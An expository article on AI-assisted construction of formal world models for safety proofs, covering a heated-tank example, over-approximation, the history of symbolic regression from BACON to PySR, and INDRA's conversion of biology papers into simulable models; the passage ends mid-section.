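# AI-assisted construction of formal world models

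## What a formal world model is and what a safety proof asks of it

A world model describes the state of some part of the world and how that state changes. People or machines use it to predict the results of actions. Epidemiologists, particle physicists and designers of aircraft controllers all work with such models. A formal world model is written in a language with exact meaning, such as equations, a simulator or a probabilistic program, so that a computer can run it and people or software can prove things about it. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) similarly calls for models that are "not only predictive but also formally analyzable". A large neural network is also exact arithmetic, but it differs in practice because an engineer can't read a million weights and object to one the way they can with a term in an equation.

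For a long time people wrote these models by hand. *Sciduction* (2012), a paper on methods for proving systems correct, still described modelling a system's environment as usually done manually. Machines now do part of this work, and safety is one reason to want them to do more. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) proposed proving AI systems safe relative to world models, but doubted that people could write accurate enough models by hand for things as complicated as an economy or an ecosystem.

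### The vocabulary, and a heated tank

A simple example of a system is a tank of liquid with an electric heater, in a room at 20 °C. The *state* of a system is what one needs to know about it now to predict what it does next. For the tank, the liquid's temperature, T, is enough. An *action* is something a controller can choose, such as setting the heater to half power, u = 0.5. The *dynamics* are the rule that gives the next state, or the state's rate of change, from the current state and action. For example, when the liquid is at 20 °C and the heater is at half power, the liquid warms by about 2 °C a minute.

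A *differential equation* states the dynamics as a rate of change. Here is the one that the tank really obeys, in °C per minute, with u running from 0 (off) to 1 (full power):

dT/dt = −0.1(T − 20) + 4u + 0.05 × 2^((T − 20)/10)

The first term is heat lost to the room. At 20 °C it is zero, and at 30 °C it cools the liquid by 1 °C a minute. The second term is heat from the heater, which adds at most 4 °C a minute. The last term is heat from a chemical reaction in the liquid, which adds 0.05 °C a minute at 20 °C and doubles with every 10 °C rise. *Chemical reaction hazards and the risk of thermal runaway*, a leaflet by Britain's Health and Safety Executive, gives this doubling as a rule of thumb for reaction rate and heat output.

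The tank has a safety limit of 80 °C. The person modeling it knows nothing about the reaction and hasn't seen the equation above. She has only a record of temperatures and heater settings from a period when u never went above 0.4, so T stayed below about 38 °C.

The numbers are invented, but the contents of real tanks can heat themselves. The European Commission's *MAHBulletin* (2016), a digest of chemical accidents, describes a 70 m³ tank of acrylic acid at Himeji in Japan, where in 2012 the acid in the upper part stayed hot and stagnant for too long. Its molecules began to join in pairs, which released heat, and that heat started polymerisation, which released more. The tank burst, killing one firefighter and injuring 36 other people. The staff had believed that the inhibitor in the liquid was enough protection, and the tank had too few thermometers for them to find out that it wasn't.

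*Model structure* is the modeller's choice of variables, terms and mechanisms, such as the tank's cooling term proportional to T − 20. A *parameter* is a number the modeller chooses within that structure, such as the 0.1 in front of that term. A *simulator* is a program that runs the dynamics forward. For the tank, it needs little more than one line in a loop: new T = old T + 0.1 × (rate of change), where 0.1 is the time step in minutes.

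A *probabilistic program* makes random choices, and its user can condition it on data to infer what is unknown. *Debugging Machine Learning Tasks* (2016) gives a small example that tosses two fair coins, discards every run in which neither comes up heads, and returns both coins. The result is a probability distribution in which the chance of two heads is one in three, up from one in four without the condition.

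The same method works on larger objects. *An Introduction to Probabilistic Programming* (van de Meent, Paige and colleagues, 2018) discusses a program that draws Captchas, the distorted strings of characters that websites use to keep bots out. Given a Captcha image, inference in effect runs the program backwards and returns a distribution over the strings that could have produced the image. Noise in one image made it impossible to tell "aG8BPY" from "aG8RPY", and the distribution reflected that uncertainty. For the tank, a modeller could draw the cooling rate at random, condition on the recorded temperatures, and get a probability distribution over cooling rates.

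### Why a proof needs a model of the surroundings

Suppose that an AI system operates the heater. An engineer can prove some things about the system from its code alone, for instance that it never sends the heater a setting above 1. She cannot prove from the code alone that the liquid stays below 80 °C, because the code does not describe the liquid. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that without a world model one can verify only how a system's outputs relate to its inputs, whereas safety concerns are mostly about how outcomes relate to inputs. An outcome, such as whether somebody is injured, also depends on what happens after the system produces its output.

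Engineers who verify ordinary software had to model its environment long before anyone wanted to verify an AI system. *Trustworthy AI* (2020) gives the example of a device driver, where a proof may need a model of the surrounding operating system, written down partly to make the assumptions about the environment explicit. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) describes the standard scheme, in which a verification tool takes a model of the system, a model of its environment and the property to check. The tool returns yes or no, and if the answer is no, it typically supplies a counterexample, a run of the system that violates the property.

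Dalrymple and colleagues name three parts for the AI case. The world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings. The *safety specification* states exactly which outcomes are acceptable, in the world model's terms; for the tank, it is "T never exceeds 80". The *verifier* is a procedure that shows the system meets the specification relative to the world model, or bounds the chance that it does not. For the tank, this could be a program that computes the highest temperature any permitted sequence of heater settings can produce.

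The model does not have to be complete. It can leave out the colour of the tank, for example, and how much detail it needs depends on the specification and on where the system will operate. But the specification can only refer to what the model contains. If the danger is that the tank bursts, and the model has no variable for pressure, nobody can state the safety requirement, let alone prove it.

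The verifier's proof is relative to the world model, so it shows only that the liquid stays below 80 °C if the tank behaves as modelled. A machine can check every step of the proof without testing whether the tank does behave that way. *Sciduction* lists incorrect environment modelling among the reasons why verification misses bugs.

In *Towards Safe World Models*, a review of 163 works, Yu (2026) argues that predictive accuracy alone cannot show that a world model is safe, because errors can also enter through observation, memory, planning or later updates. Accuracy is also an average over the situations tested, while a safety proof is usually about rare situations.

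### How a model can be wrong

The mildest case is a wrong parameter. Tea at 80 °C in a room at 20 °C, with a cooling rate of 0.1 per minute, cools to about 42 °C after ten minutes. A model with the right structure but a rate of 0.12 predicts 38 °C, which is slightly off, and more measurements of the same kind will usually improve the estimate of the rate. A modeller can also include uncertainty about the parameter in the model, as Seshia and colleagues recommend for models learned from data, so that the proof has to hold for every plausible value.

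A missing mechanism is worse, because no parameter setting can represent something the model's structure leaves out. In December 2007 a runaway reaction destroyed the T2 Laboratories plant in Jacksonville, Florida, and killed four employees. The likely cause was an inadequate cooling system, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *CSB Releases Final T2 Laboratories Explosion Report* (2009), and investigators from the U.S. Chemical Safety Board concluded that the company had not recognised all the hazards of its process. Tests after the accident, summarised in the ACS GCI Pharmaceutical Roundtable's *Further Analysis of the T2 Incident & Recommended Reading*, found that just under 200 °C the solvent decomposed violently enough to wreck the test cells, even without one of the main ingredients. T2 had no formal world model, so the case is only an analogy, but an equation for the intended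 reaction would have had no term for the solvent's decomposition.

This sort of ignorance persists. In 2024, an explosion at a food-colouring plant in Louisville, Kentucky, killed two workers. When the Board reported on it, its chairman said that the pressure relief system was not designed for such a reaction (Insurance Journal, *Kentucky Food-Color Plant Was ‘Catastrophe Waiting to Happen,’ CSB Says*, 2026).

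Another mistake is to rely on a model outside the conditions under which it was built and tested, even if it works well within them. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without needing its test driver. That record supports a low estimate of the car's failure rate, but no longer does once human drivers get used to such cars and drive more aggressively around them, even though the car itself has not changed. Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, observes that the operating assumptions and limits of learned world models are often not part of the model itself, so a user may go beyond them without warning.

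One remedy is to include the range in what is proved or monitored. Seshia and colleagues want designers to extract the assumptions under which the proof holds and have the system monitor them while it runs. This helps with written assumptions, but less with a missing mechanism, which nobody has thought to write down. The two errors often occur together. The solvent at T2 was presumably harmless enough at room temperature, so a model that omitted its decomposition would have passed any test at that temperature.

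In some domains the dynamics can be exactly right. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) considers environments whose rules somebody has declared in symbols. Once a program reproduces those rules exactly, any remaining error lies in the specification or in perception, the step that translates the real situation into symbols. This is a real gain for a board game, but nobody has declared the rules for a tank of chemicals, so a model of the tank could still have the wrong dynamics.

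### Being right without being exact

A safety proof does not need an exact model. If the tank starts at 20 °C and the heater stays at or below 0.4, it is true that the temperature stays below 50 °C. This claim gives neither the actual peak of about 38 °C nor the time at which the tank reaches it, but it is enough to prove that the temperature stays below a limit of 80 °C. Similarly, a *sound over-approximation* is a model that allows every behaviour the real system can show, and possibly more. If none of the behaviours it allows is dangerous, the real system cannot behave dangerously either.

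Control engineers have made this precise. Lützow, Urbano and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems*, write Y_k for the set of all outputs that a system can produce at time step k, given a starting state and a sequence of inputs. The model is conformant if

Y_k(model) ⊇ Y_k(real system)

for every k, every admissible start and every admissible input. Safety then comes down to checking that the model's set never touches the set of unsafe outputs.

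Another construction divides the state space into finitely many cells. A model of the tank could use temperature bands of 10 °C and allow a move from one band to another whenever some temperature in the first can reach the second within a minute. *S³* (2026) calls such a finite model sound if it covers all the states, starting states and one-step moves of the original. Because a tank at 29 °C can pass 30 °C within a minute, a sound model must allow the move from the 20s to the 30s. It then also allows that move for a tank at 20 °C, which can gain at most about 4 °C in that time. A verifier using the bands will therefore take into account some histories that could never happen.

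Too much over-approximation makes the method useless. If the temperature must stay below 80 °C, the claim that it stays below 500 °C is safer to make than the claim that it stays below 50 °C, but it can't show that the limit is met. For a car in rush-hour traffic, Seshia and colleagues expect over-approximation to produce so many false alarms that verification becomes useless, and they doubt that anyone could list all the relevant variables. Dalrymple and colleagues are more hopeful. They would model people as a set of possible behaviours and require the proof to hold for each one, which avoids having to predict what any person will do. Judging from the two papers, the main disagreement seems to be whether a set wide enough to cover what pedestrians do can be narrow enough to let a car move.

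It is harder to know whether the set is wide enough, because the definition above covers all admissible inputs and no experimenter can try them all. Lützow and colleagues therefore start from an ordinary model, add bounded uncertainty to it, and look for the smallest uncertainty that puts every measured run inside the predicted set. This accounts for unmodelled effects as well as parameter errors, as long as those effects showed up in the measurements, and it comes with a statistical guarantee of coverage. They tried it on a test bench for car brakes, treating the hydraulic unit as a black box. The procedure seems sensible, and much better than guessing a margin. However, the guarantee depends on how closely the test runs resemble later use, and an effect too weak to notice in any of the tests will not have widened the set.

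### Where machines get their models

A machine can draw on three kinds of material to write a world model. One is measurements, such as the tank's record of temperatures and heater settings. The machine can search for dynamics that reproduce these measurements. The record is direct evidence about this tank, but only for the conditions in which the tank has operated.

It can also use written literature, such as papers, manuals and tables of reaction rates, which may describe a mechanism that the measurements barely show. For example, a free safety leaflet gives the rule that reaction heat doubles with every 10 °C rise, but using the rule requires first suspecting that the tank contains a reaction.

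The third source is the knowledge a language model gained in training. The model can write a simulator of a heated tank, for example, without being given measurements or papers. Dalrymple and colleagues like the idea of language models writing probabilistic programs because the approach scales and people can read the programs. They expect the main difficulty to be making the programs' predictions accurate.

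## Searching for formulas in data, from the 1970s to 2023

*Symbolic regression* searches for a formula that fits the data, whereas ordinary curve fitting only adjusts the numbers in a formula that somebody has chosen. For the heated tank, a program would receive three columns of data (the temperature T, the heater setting u and how fast T was changing) and look for an expression in T and u that reproduces the third column. If it finds one, that expression is a small formal world model.

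### BACON and its three rules

Gerwin described one of the earliest programs of this kind in 1974, according to Langley and Zytkow (1988), in *Data-Driven Approaches to Empirical Discovery*. It looked for a trend in ten pairs of numbers, guessed a function with that trend, subtracted it, and started again on whatever was left over. BACON, a series of programs that Langley began publishing in 1977 and developed with colleagues, was more general. Its rules for relating two columns of numbers, X and Y, were very simple:

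- If X rises as Y rises, compute the ratio X/Y.
- If X rises as Y falls, compute the product XY.
- If X is nearly constant, propose that it always has that value.

BACON can apply its rules to the columns they produce, just as it does to the measured ones. The table shows the rules applied to real planets. D is a planet's distance from the Sun as a multiple of the Earth's, and P is its orbital period in Earth years. *Rediscovering Kepler’s Third Law* (Wolfram, 2019) lists the modern values.

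| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.61 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Earth | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 0.81 | 1.23 | 1.00 |
| Jupiter | 5.20 | 11.86 | 0.44 | 2.28 | 1.00 |

A planet's distance from the Sun (D) and its orbital period (P) rise together, so the program computes D/P. That ratio falls as D rises, so the program multiplies it by D and gets D²/P. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so the program multiplies those two and gets D³/P², which is the same for every planet, as Kepler's third law states.

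To find laws with several variables, BACON varied one variable at a time and treated the slopes and intercepts it found as new data. Langley (1979) reported in *Rediscovering Physics with BACON.3* that the program had rediscovered versions of Ohm's law, Coulomb's law and the ideal gas law, among others.

How impressive this is depends on where the numbers came from. In *Models of Scientific Discovery*, Heeffer writes that the first version of BACON got Kepler's law from three imaginary planets, whose figures its developers had made up to fit exactly. A later version used real distances. Heeffer also discusses the bending of light as it enters water, for which the developers gave BACON the sines of the angles, which is most of the answer. For centuries the main authority on refraction was a table of Ptolemy's, which perfectly fits a different law, in which an incoming angle of i tens of degrees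 gives a refracted angle of (33i − i²)/4 degrees. At 80° this gives 50°, where the sine law gives about 48°. According to Heeffer, Ptolemy filled in the table by arithmetic, making each step half a degree smaller than the last. A program that searched the table for a formula could have found Ptolemy's arithmetic instead of the behaviour of light.

BACON also could not find where a law stops holding. Langley and Zytkow mention Black's law, which gives the final temperature of two substances after mixing and fails if one of them freezes or boils. Zytkow's successor program, FAHRENHEIT, found such limits by changing one variable in ever larger steps until the law failed, then repeatedly halving the gap between the last value where the law held and the first where it failed. The tank's record does not show where its law fails. But FAHRENHEIT ran its experiments in a simulated environment, and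 finding the limit on a real tank would mean overheating it.

### Breeding formulas

BACON could combine columns only through products, ratios and straight lines. Around 1990 John Koza popularised *genetic programming*, a much freer search. The program represents each formula as a tree, as *Symbolic Regression is NP-hard* (Virgolin and Pissis, 2022) describes. The leaves are variables and constants, and every other node is an operation on the branches below it. The tree for 0.1 × (20 − T) + 4 × u has a plus sign at the top, with the cooling term on one side and the heating term on the other. It has nine nodes, four of them operations.

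A simple version of the search goes like this:

1. Generate a large population of random trees.
2. Run each tree on the data and measure its error.
3. Draw a few trees at random and take the best of them as a parent.
4. Copy the parent with a change. *Mutation* alters one part of the tree, for example turning 4 × u into 4 × T. *Crossover* swaps a branch with another tree, so that a formula with a good cooling term can pick up a good heating term from elsewhere.
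5. Put the new tree in place of a weak one, and go back to step 3.

Random changes are a poor way to find a number like 0.1. A formula with the right shape but the wrong constants may also score worse than one with the wrong shape, and be discarded. Many programs therefore periodically adjust the constants in each formula with an ordinary numerical optimiser. Cranmer (2023), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl*, says this significantly improves the discovery of equations with real-valued constants.

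Low error alone is a bad criterion, because a long enough formula can fit the noise. The usual remedy is to record the most accurate formula found at each length. The error falls steeply at first as length increases, then levels off, and the user looks for the point where extra length no longer improves accuracy much. Some programs make this choice automatically by minimizing the sum of the error and a penalty proportional to length.

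On the tank's record, where T never passed 38 °C, this preference for short formulas leads to the wrong equation. The true equation includes a chemical reaction and takes 19 nodes. The nine-node formula 0.093 × (20.4 − T) + 4 × u omits the reaction, but in that range its error never exceeds about 0.01 °C per minute, because slightly weaker cooling has nearly the same effect as a little extra heat. Almost any trade-off between error and length would therefore favour the shorter formula. It predicts that the tank levels off at about 63 °C at full power, while the real tank passes 80 °C and keeps heating.

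### Why the search is hard

A program could in principle try every formula, shortest first. *AI Feynman* (Udrescu and Tegmark, 2019) notes that s symbols can form sⁿ strings of length n. With 15 symbols and a length of 20, there are about 3 × 10²³ strings, although many are not grammatical formulas. Allowing arbitrary constants makes the number infinite.

Virgolin and Pissis proved that clever methods can't remove the difficulty altogether. With an unlimited supply of stamps worth 6, 9 and 20 cents, you can make 44 cents (20 + 6 + 6 + 6 + 6) but not 43. Deciding whether a given total can be made is a well-known problem called unbounded subset sum. For long lists of large values, nobody has a method whose running time grows only as a fixed power of the size of the problem, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

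Suppose a symbolic regression program is given a single row of data, x₁ = 6, x₂ = 9, x₃ = 20 and y = 44, and may use only addition. A formula with zero error exists exactly when the stamps can make the total; here it is x₃ + x₁ + x₁ + x₁ + x₁. A program that always found the best formula quickly would therefore solve every stamp problem quickly, which makes symbolic regression *NP-hard*. Virgolin and Pissis showed that it remains NP-hard if formulas may contain arbitrary constants. *Prove Symbolic Regression is NP-hard by Symbol Graph* (2024) argues that their proof has a limitation but reaches the same conclusion by a different method.

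The theorem is about the worst case, and the formulas that scientists want may be much easier to find than sums of stamps. But it affects what a user can conclude when a search stops. According to Virgolin and Pissis, existing programs either don't guarantee that they have found the best formula or guarantee it only within a small family of formulas. So if a program doesn't find a better formula, that is weak evidence that none exists.

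### Pendulums, and a dispute about built-in physics

In *Distilling free-form natural laws from experimental data* (2009), Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson searched motion-tracking data for quantities that stay constant while a system moves, as energy does in a frictionless pendulum. Their systems included a double pendulum, in which one pendulum hangs from another.

Such a search can return formulas that are always constant, such as 7 or sin²θ + cos²θ, and so reveal nothing about pendulums. Schmidt and Lipson therefore required that a formula could be used to predict how the variables change together. For example, a unit mass on a spring of stiffness k has energy v²/2 + kx²/2, where x is its position and v its velocity. If the energy is constant, a small change dx in position must come with a change of −(kx/v)dx in velocity, which the program can compare with the data. No such relation can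 be derived from the number 7, so the test rejects it.

Hillar and Sommer found in *Comment on the article "Distilling free-form natural laws from experimental data"* (2012) that the published test for systems with more than two variables cannot reject any formula. The test's definition already contains the measured ratio of changes, and everything else cancels algebraically, so every formula gets the same perfect score.

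They supposed that Schmidt and Lipson had really used a slightly different test, and tried to reconstruct it. Their reconstruction works, but they argued that this is because it has mechanics built in. The condition it checks follows from Hamilton's equations, a standard formulation of classical mechanics, or, with a sign changed, from Newton's second law. This would also explain why the program found the double pendulum's energy but not its Lagrangian, another central quantity in mechanics. They concluded that the claim to have found such laws without prior knowledge of physics appeared to be false. *Science*, which had published the original paper, rejected their comment.

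A reader can check the cancellation in a few lines of algebra. The criticism that the test has physics built in seems right for the double pendulum but too strong for a single spring. With one position and one velocity, the reconstructed condition requires only that the formula's value stay constant over time, which is the definition of a conserved quantity. With several moving parts, it requires each position to balance against its own velocity separately, and that is a fact about mechanics. *Discovering Causal Relations and Equations from Data* (2023), a review, still repeats the original claim without mentioning any physics in the test.

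Schmidt and Lipson's method became a program called Eureqa. Cranmer credits it with helping make symbolic regression practical on noisy scientific data, but it became a closed commercial product and fell out of common use in the sciences.

### AI Feynman

Udrescu and Tegmark explicitly built assumptions about physics into their program. They reasoned that most possible formulas are extremely complicated, but formulas in physics textbooks tend to have features that let a program break the problem into smaller ones. Their example is the gravitational force between two bodies, which depends on nine variables: the constant G, two masses and six coordinates.

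The program first uses units to reduce the nine variables to six variables without units. It can do this because both sides of an equation must have the same units, so the variables can appear only in certain combinations. Next it trains a neural network on the data to estimate the force at points where there is no measurement. It uses the network to look for *symmetry*, for instance by adding the same amount to two variables. If the output stays the same, only their difference matters, so it can replace both variables. The program makes two such replacements, which leaves four variables.

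The program then tests for *separability*, which means checking whether the function is a product or sum of parts that share no variables. For a product, f(x, y) should equal f(x, c₂) × f(c₁, y) / f(c₁, c₂) for fixed values c₁ and c₂. In the gravity example, the mass ratio separates from the other variables. The program can solve the remaining pieces by fitting polynomials because they are small. For other equations, it tries all short formulas in turn.

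To test the program, Udrescu and Tegmark took 100 equations from the *Feynman Lectures on Physics* and generated 100,000 rows of data from each. With up to two hours per equation, AI Feynman recovered all 100 and Eureqa recovered 71 (68 according to the paper's conclusions). Udrescu and Tegmark had tuned AI Feynman on these same equations, so its perfect score means less than it seems to. A better test was a set of 20 harder equations that they didn't use until the tuning was finished. AI Feynman recovered 18 of these and Eureqa recovered 3. One of the two that AI Feynman missed would have taken its brute-force search about 100 times the age of the universe.

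On a third set, mostly rather arbitrary combinations of functions, AI Feynman solved 67% and Eureqa 49%. The smaller lead suggests that much of AI Feynman's advantage depends on regularities found in the formulas of physics. With 1% noise in the output, the program recovered fewer than half of the 100 equations. *AI Feynman 2.0* (Udrescu, Tan and colleagues, 2020) presented a version that typically tolerated far more noise and looked for the most accurate formula at each level of complexity.

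### PySR and a common benchmark

Cranmer released PySR, a free program for scientists, in 2020 and described it in full in 2023. It uses genetic programming with several refinements. By default, 40 populations of 1,000 formulas evolve separately and occasionally exchange members. A new formula replaces the oldest in its population instead of the worst, which stops an early success from taking over. After each round of mutation and crossover, the program simplifies the formulas and fits their constants. It doesn't simplify after every change because a pointless formula can lead to a useful one. For example, x·x − x·x equals zero, but one mutation can turn it into x·x − x·y.

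PySR also uses an unusual length penalty, which falls on whichever lengths are currently common in the population. This keeps the search working on short, rough formulas and long, accurate ones at the same time. PySR outputs the best formula it finds at each length.

For a long time it was unclear which of these programs was best, because researchers typically chose which rivals to test against. *Where are we now* (2018) tried to fix this by comparing four symbolic regression methods and ten standard machine-learning methods on 94 problems. SRBench, a larger benchmark that William La Cava and colleagues published in 2021, has 130 problems with a known formula and 122 without one, according to *Scaling Up Unbiased Search-based Symbolic Regression* (2025). Virgolin and Pissis report that Operon was the most accurate program on SRBench and that GP-GOMEA was best at finding short formulas of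 decent accuracy. Both programs use genetic programming.

A good score on SRBench does not guarantee good results in a particular science. *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression* (2025) describes a later comparison in which most of the 12 methods tested did poorly on 28 cosmology datasets. In *Call for Action*, Aldeia, Cranmer and colleagues (2025) nearly doubled the number of methods in SRBench and still found it difficult to compare them fairly. They want researchers to standardise how they tune the methods and how much computing time each one gets.

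### Newton's law from the planets

Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, used PySR to search for the law of gravity in the motions of 31 bodies, including the Sun, the planets and the larger moons. Searching the orbits directly would have been too slow, so they first trained a neural network on 30 years of positions to predict each body's acceleration, with one adjustable number per body to represent its mass. They then used PySR to search for a formula that approximated the part of the network that computes the force between two bodies.

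PySR tested over a hundred million formulas, and the one with the best balance of accuracy and length was Newton's, in which the force is proportional to both masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance. The formula predicted orbits better than the network it came from, whose predictions drifted after some months. When Lemos and colleagues replaced the network with the formula and estimated the masses again, the average error fell from about 9% to 1.6%. The estimates were worst for bodies such as small moons, which hardly move anything else, so the data contain little information about their mass.

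The researchers say openly how much they supplied by hand. The network had Newton's second and third laws built in. It divided each force by the body's mass to get an acceleration, and it made the forces between two bodies equal and opposite. It worked with distances between bodies instead of absolute positions, and the training data included random rotations to teach it that direction in space doesn't matter. The researchers also chose spherical coordinates and logarithmic scales, and limited PySR to the four operations of arithmetic. The search still had to find the central part of the law, which is how the force depends on the masses and the distance.

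The data came from NASA's HORIZONS service, sampled every 30 minutes. No telescope follows 31 bodies that closely, so such tables come from calculations that already assume gravity and fit it to observations. Like the numbers in Ptolemy's table, these were generated by a formula, in this case the correct one.

### From known formulas to unknown ones

Psychologists have given people the same problem as BACON. In *Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes*, 14 participants received the planets' distances and periods without being told what the numbers represented, and four of them found Kepler's third law. Their task was easier than Kepler's because the experimenters gave them only the two relevant variables.

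*Rediscovering the Lunar Equation of the Centre with AI Feynman* (2025) notes that symbolic regression still depends on experts to prepare the data, and especially to choose the coordinates. A researcher who already knows the formula knows which coordinates and operations will make it short, and will recognise it in the output. Rediscoveries are therefore good evidence that a search can find a formula when given the right coordinates and operations, but much weaker evidence that someone studying an unknown system will choose them correctly or know which candidate formula to believe. Lemos and colleagues recommend treating the candidates as a shortlist for further experiments.

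Udrescu and Tegmark ended their paper by looking forward to the first time a computer would discover a useful and previously unknown physics formula by symbolic regression. Later programs that use language models to propose formulas can bring in more background knowledge, but the person with the tank would have had to work without it. No search could write the reaction term in its true form unless she included exponentials in the list of permitted operations, and even then her record below 38 °C would provide almost no evidence for using one.

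## Turning scientific papers into mechanistic models, from 2014

The woman with the tank might have found the reaction in a library, even though her own measurements barely show it. Other people have heated similar liquids further than she dares to, or mixed the ingredients in a test tube, and published the results.

Cell biologists rely heavily on such papers. When a growth factor reaches a cell, many enzymes become active at about the same time. If a protein called ERK then changes, measurements of the cell may not show which enzyme changed it. A biochemist can test one enzyme by purifying it and putting it in a tube with ERK. The result then appears in a paper as a sentence such as "MEK phosphorylates ERK", which means that the enzyme MEK attaches a phosphate group to ERK.

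There are too many of these sentences for people to collect. PubMed, an index of biomedical papers, grows by more than a million articles a year (Valenzuela-Escárcega, Babur and colleagues, 2018, *Large-scale automated machine reading discovers new cancer-driving mechanisms*). Pathway Commons combines 22 databases that experts filled by hand. Its creators estimate that it covers only 1–3% of the literature (cited in Bachman, Gyori and Sorger, 2023, *Automated assembly of molecular mechanisms at scale from text mining*).

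### From a sentence to a rate equation

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, funded Big Mechanism, an attempt to have machines read scientific papers. The programme ran from 2014 to 2018 (University of Pittsburgh, 2018). It focused on the signalling pathways involved in cancer, which are chains of proteins that switch one another on and off. *Automated detection of discourse segment and experimental types* lists the programme's three parts: reading (extracting findings from papers), assembly (organising them) and reasoning (using the result to explain something).

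INDRA, a program from Harvard Medical School, turns sentences such as "MEK phosphorylates ERK" into models that can be simulated. Gyori, Bachman and colleagues (2017) describe how it works in *From word models to executable models of signaling networks using automated assembly*.

INDRA first passes the sentence to a separate reading system, which works out the grammar and picks out an event (phosphorylation), its cause (MEK) and the protein it affects (ERK). The wording should not matter much. Gyori and colleagues tried eleven rewordings of "Wip1 inactivates ATM", another sentence about proteins, and eight gave the right result. Of the three that failed, one had a spelling mistake and another had a grammatical mistake.

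The next step is *grounding*, which matches each name to a database entry. MEK1 and MAP2K1 are names for the same protein, so both have to lead to one entry. A single name can also have several meanings. "ER" can stand for endoplasmic reticulum, estrogen receptor or emergency room, so later versions of INDRA use the surrounding text to guess which one the writer meant.

INDRA then fills in a template called a Statement. The template for phosphorylation has slots for the enzyme, the protein it acts on, and the site where the phosphate goes. Our sentence doesn't give a site, so INDRA leaves that slot blank, following a rule that Gyori and colleagues call "don't know, don't write".

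A simulation can't run on blanks, so at the last step the user picks a *policy*, a recipe for turning each kind of Statement into reactions. The simplest policy makes the rate proportional to the amounts of both proteins:

d[pERK]/dt = k[MEK][ERK]

Square brackets mean concentration, and pERK is ERK with its phosphate. This has one unknown number, k, but it ignores the fact that each MEK molecule can only work on one ERK molecule at a time. A more realistic policy has MEK and ERK first bind into a pair, C, which either falls apart again or releases MEK and pERK:

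dC/dt = k₁[MEK][ERK] − (k₂ + k₃)C

d[pERK]/dt = k₃C

This has three unknown numbers, and the most detailed of the four policies that Gyori and colleagues compare has five. More detail isn't always better, because experiments may be unable to determine all those numbers. If the user has no measurements, INDRA fills in plausible defaults. Most of the finished model therefore comes from somewhere other than the sentence:

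| Part of the model | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| MEK attaches phosphate to ERK | the sentence |
| Which proteins "MEK" and "ERK" refer to | a database |
| Binding first, then release | the user's choice of policy |
| k₁ = 10⁶ per molar per second, k₂ = 0.1 and k₃ = 100 per second | INDRA's defaults |
| How much MEK and ERK the cell contains | the user, or another default |
| Whatever removes the phosphate again | missing |

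The sentence can describe reactions of very different speeds, depending on the rate constants. At the default values, 0.1 micromolar of MEK phosphorylates half of 1 micromolar of ERK in about seven seconds. If k₃ is 0.1 instead of 100, it takes about a minute.

The blanks cause a subtler problem. A blank in a Statement means that nobody knows the detail, but INDRA treats anything unspecified in the reaction rules as irrelevant. In cells, an enzyme called RAF switches MEK on by phosphorylating it, which our sentence doesn't mention. In a model built from that sentence alone, MEK works whether or not RAF has switched it on. The model would therefore predict that vemurafenib, a melanoma drug that blocks a mutated form of RAF, has no effect on ERK, but in at least one line of melanoma cells, the drug at first suppresses ERK phosphorylation completely.

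### What biologists leave out

Gyori and colleagues found that a good summary can leave out much of what a model needs when they tried to model p53, a protein that responds to DNA damage. A well-known review article uses a diagram to explain that p53 levels rise and fall in pulses after one kind of DNA break and stay high after another. Gyori's team described the diagram's arrows in five or six short sentences for each case and gave them to INDRA, but the resulting models showed neither behaviour.

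The diagram had left out the processes that switch off two of the proteins, probably to keep it simple. Adding sentences for these processes fixed the second case but still produced no pulses. Pulses need a delay, which the researchers introduced by adding that a protein called ATM activates itself. The wording was also critical. "Active ATM phosphorylates another ATM molecule" gave pulses, but "ATM phosphorylates itself", which a biologist might easily write to mean the same thing, gave none in a more detailed version of the model at any parameter values they tried.

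Running a model is a good way to find gaps in an explanation. But the researchers already knew that p53 should pulse, so they could tell that something was missing and keep adding mechanisms until p53 pulsed in the model. Experiments supported the mechanisms they added. Someone modelling a less familiar system would not know what behaviour to expect, so a model with a missing mechanism might look reasonable.

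### How often the machines misread

The p53 sentences were short and written for the purpose, and real papers are much harder to read. Bachman and colleagues ran six reading systems on 567,507 articles about human genes, about two thirds of them as abstracts only. Together with existing databases, this gave about 6.7 million Statements. They filtered out hypotheses, Statements with names that INDRA couldn't match, and any not about human genes. This left 2.9 million, or about 900,000 after merging duplicates.

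Two of the researchers then checked a sample of Statements against the original sentences. They sorted the Statements by *mentions*, the number of times a reading system had extracted each one from a sentence. The table shows how many were correct.

| Reading system | 1 mention | 2 mentions | 10 mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLIMS-P | 87 of 109 (80%) | 24 of 26 (92%) | 25 of 25 (100%) |
| TRIPS | 158 of 199 (79%) | 46 of 51 (90%) | 9 of 10 (90%) |
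| MedScan | 63 of 96 (66%) | 22 of 31 (71%) | 13 of 19 (68%) |
| Reach | 57 of 119 (48%) | 26 of 41 (63%) | 20 of 24 (83%) |
| Sparser | 9 of 25 (36%) | 13 of 25 (52%) | 19 of 21 (90%) |

The left-hand column matters most because 63% of Statements rested on a single sentence or database entry. RLIMS-P probably scores high partly because it extracts only phosphorylation. The scores in the right-hand column are also slightly inflated. The researchers counted a Statement as correct if at least one of its mentions was, so a system with ten mentions of a Statement had ten chances to get it right.

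Some of the mistakes are ones no human reader would make. Three systems took the sentence "our preliminary attempts have not identified direct phosphorylation of PPARγ by MST2" to mean that MST2 phosphorylates PPARγ. Others confused proteins with similar names, linked unrelated halves of a sentence as cause and effect, or mistook activation for inhibition.

### Belief scores and repeated claims

Sparser wrongly extracted from ten different papers the claim that the proteins MAOA and MAOB bind to each other. The papers reported a statistical "association", which the program treated as physical binding. A program usually misreads the same word in the same way, so ten such errors are much more likely than they would be if the errors were independent.

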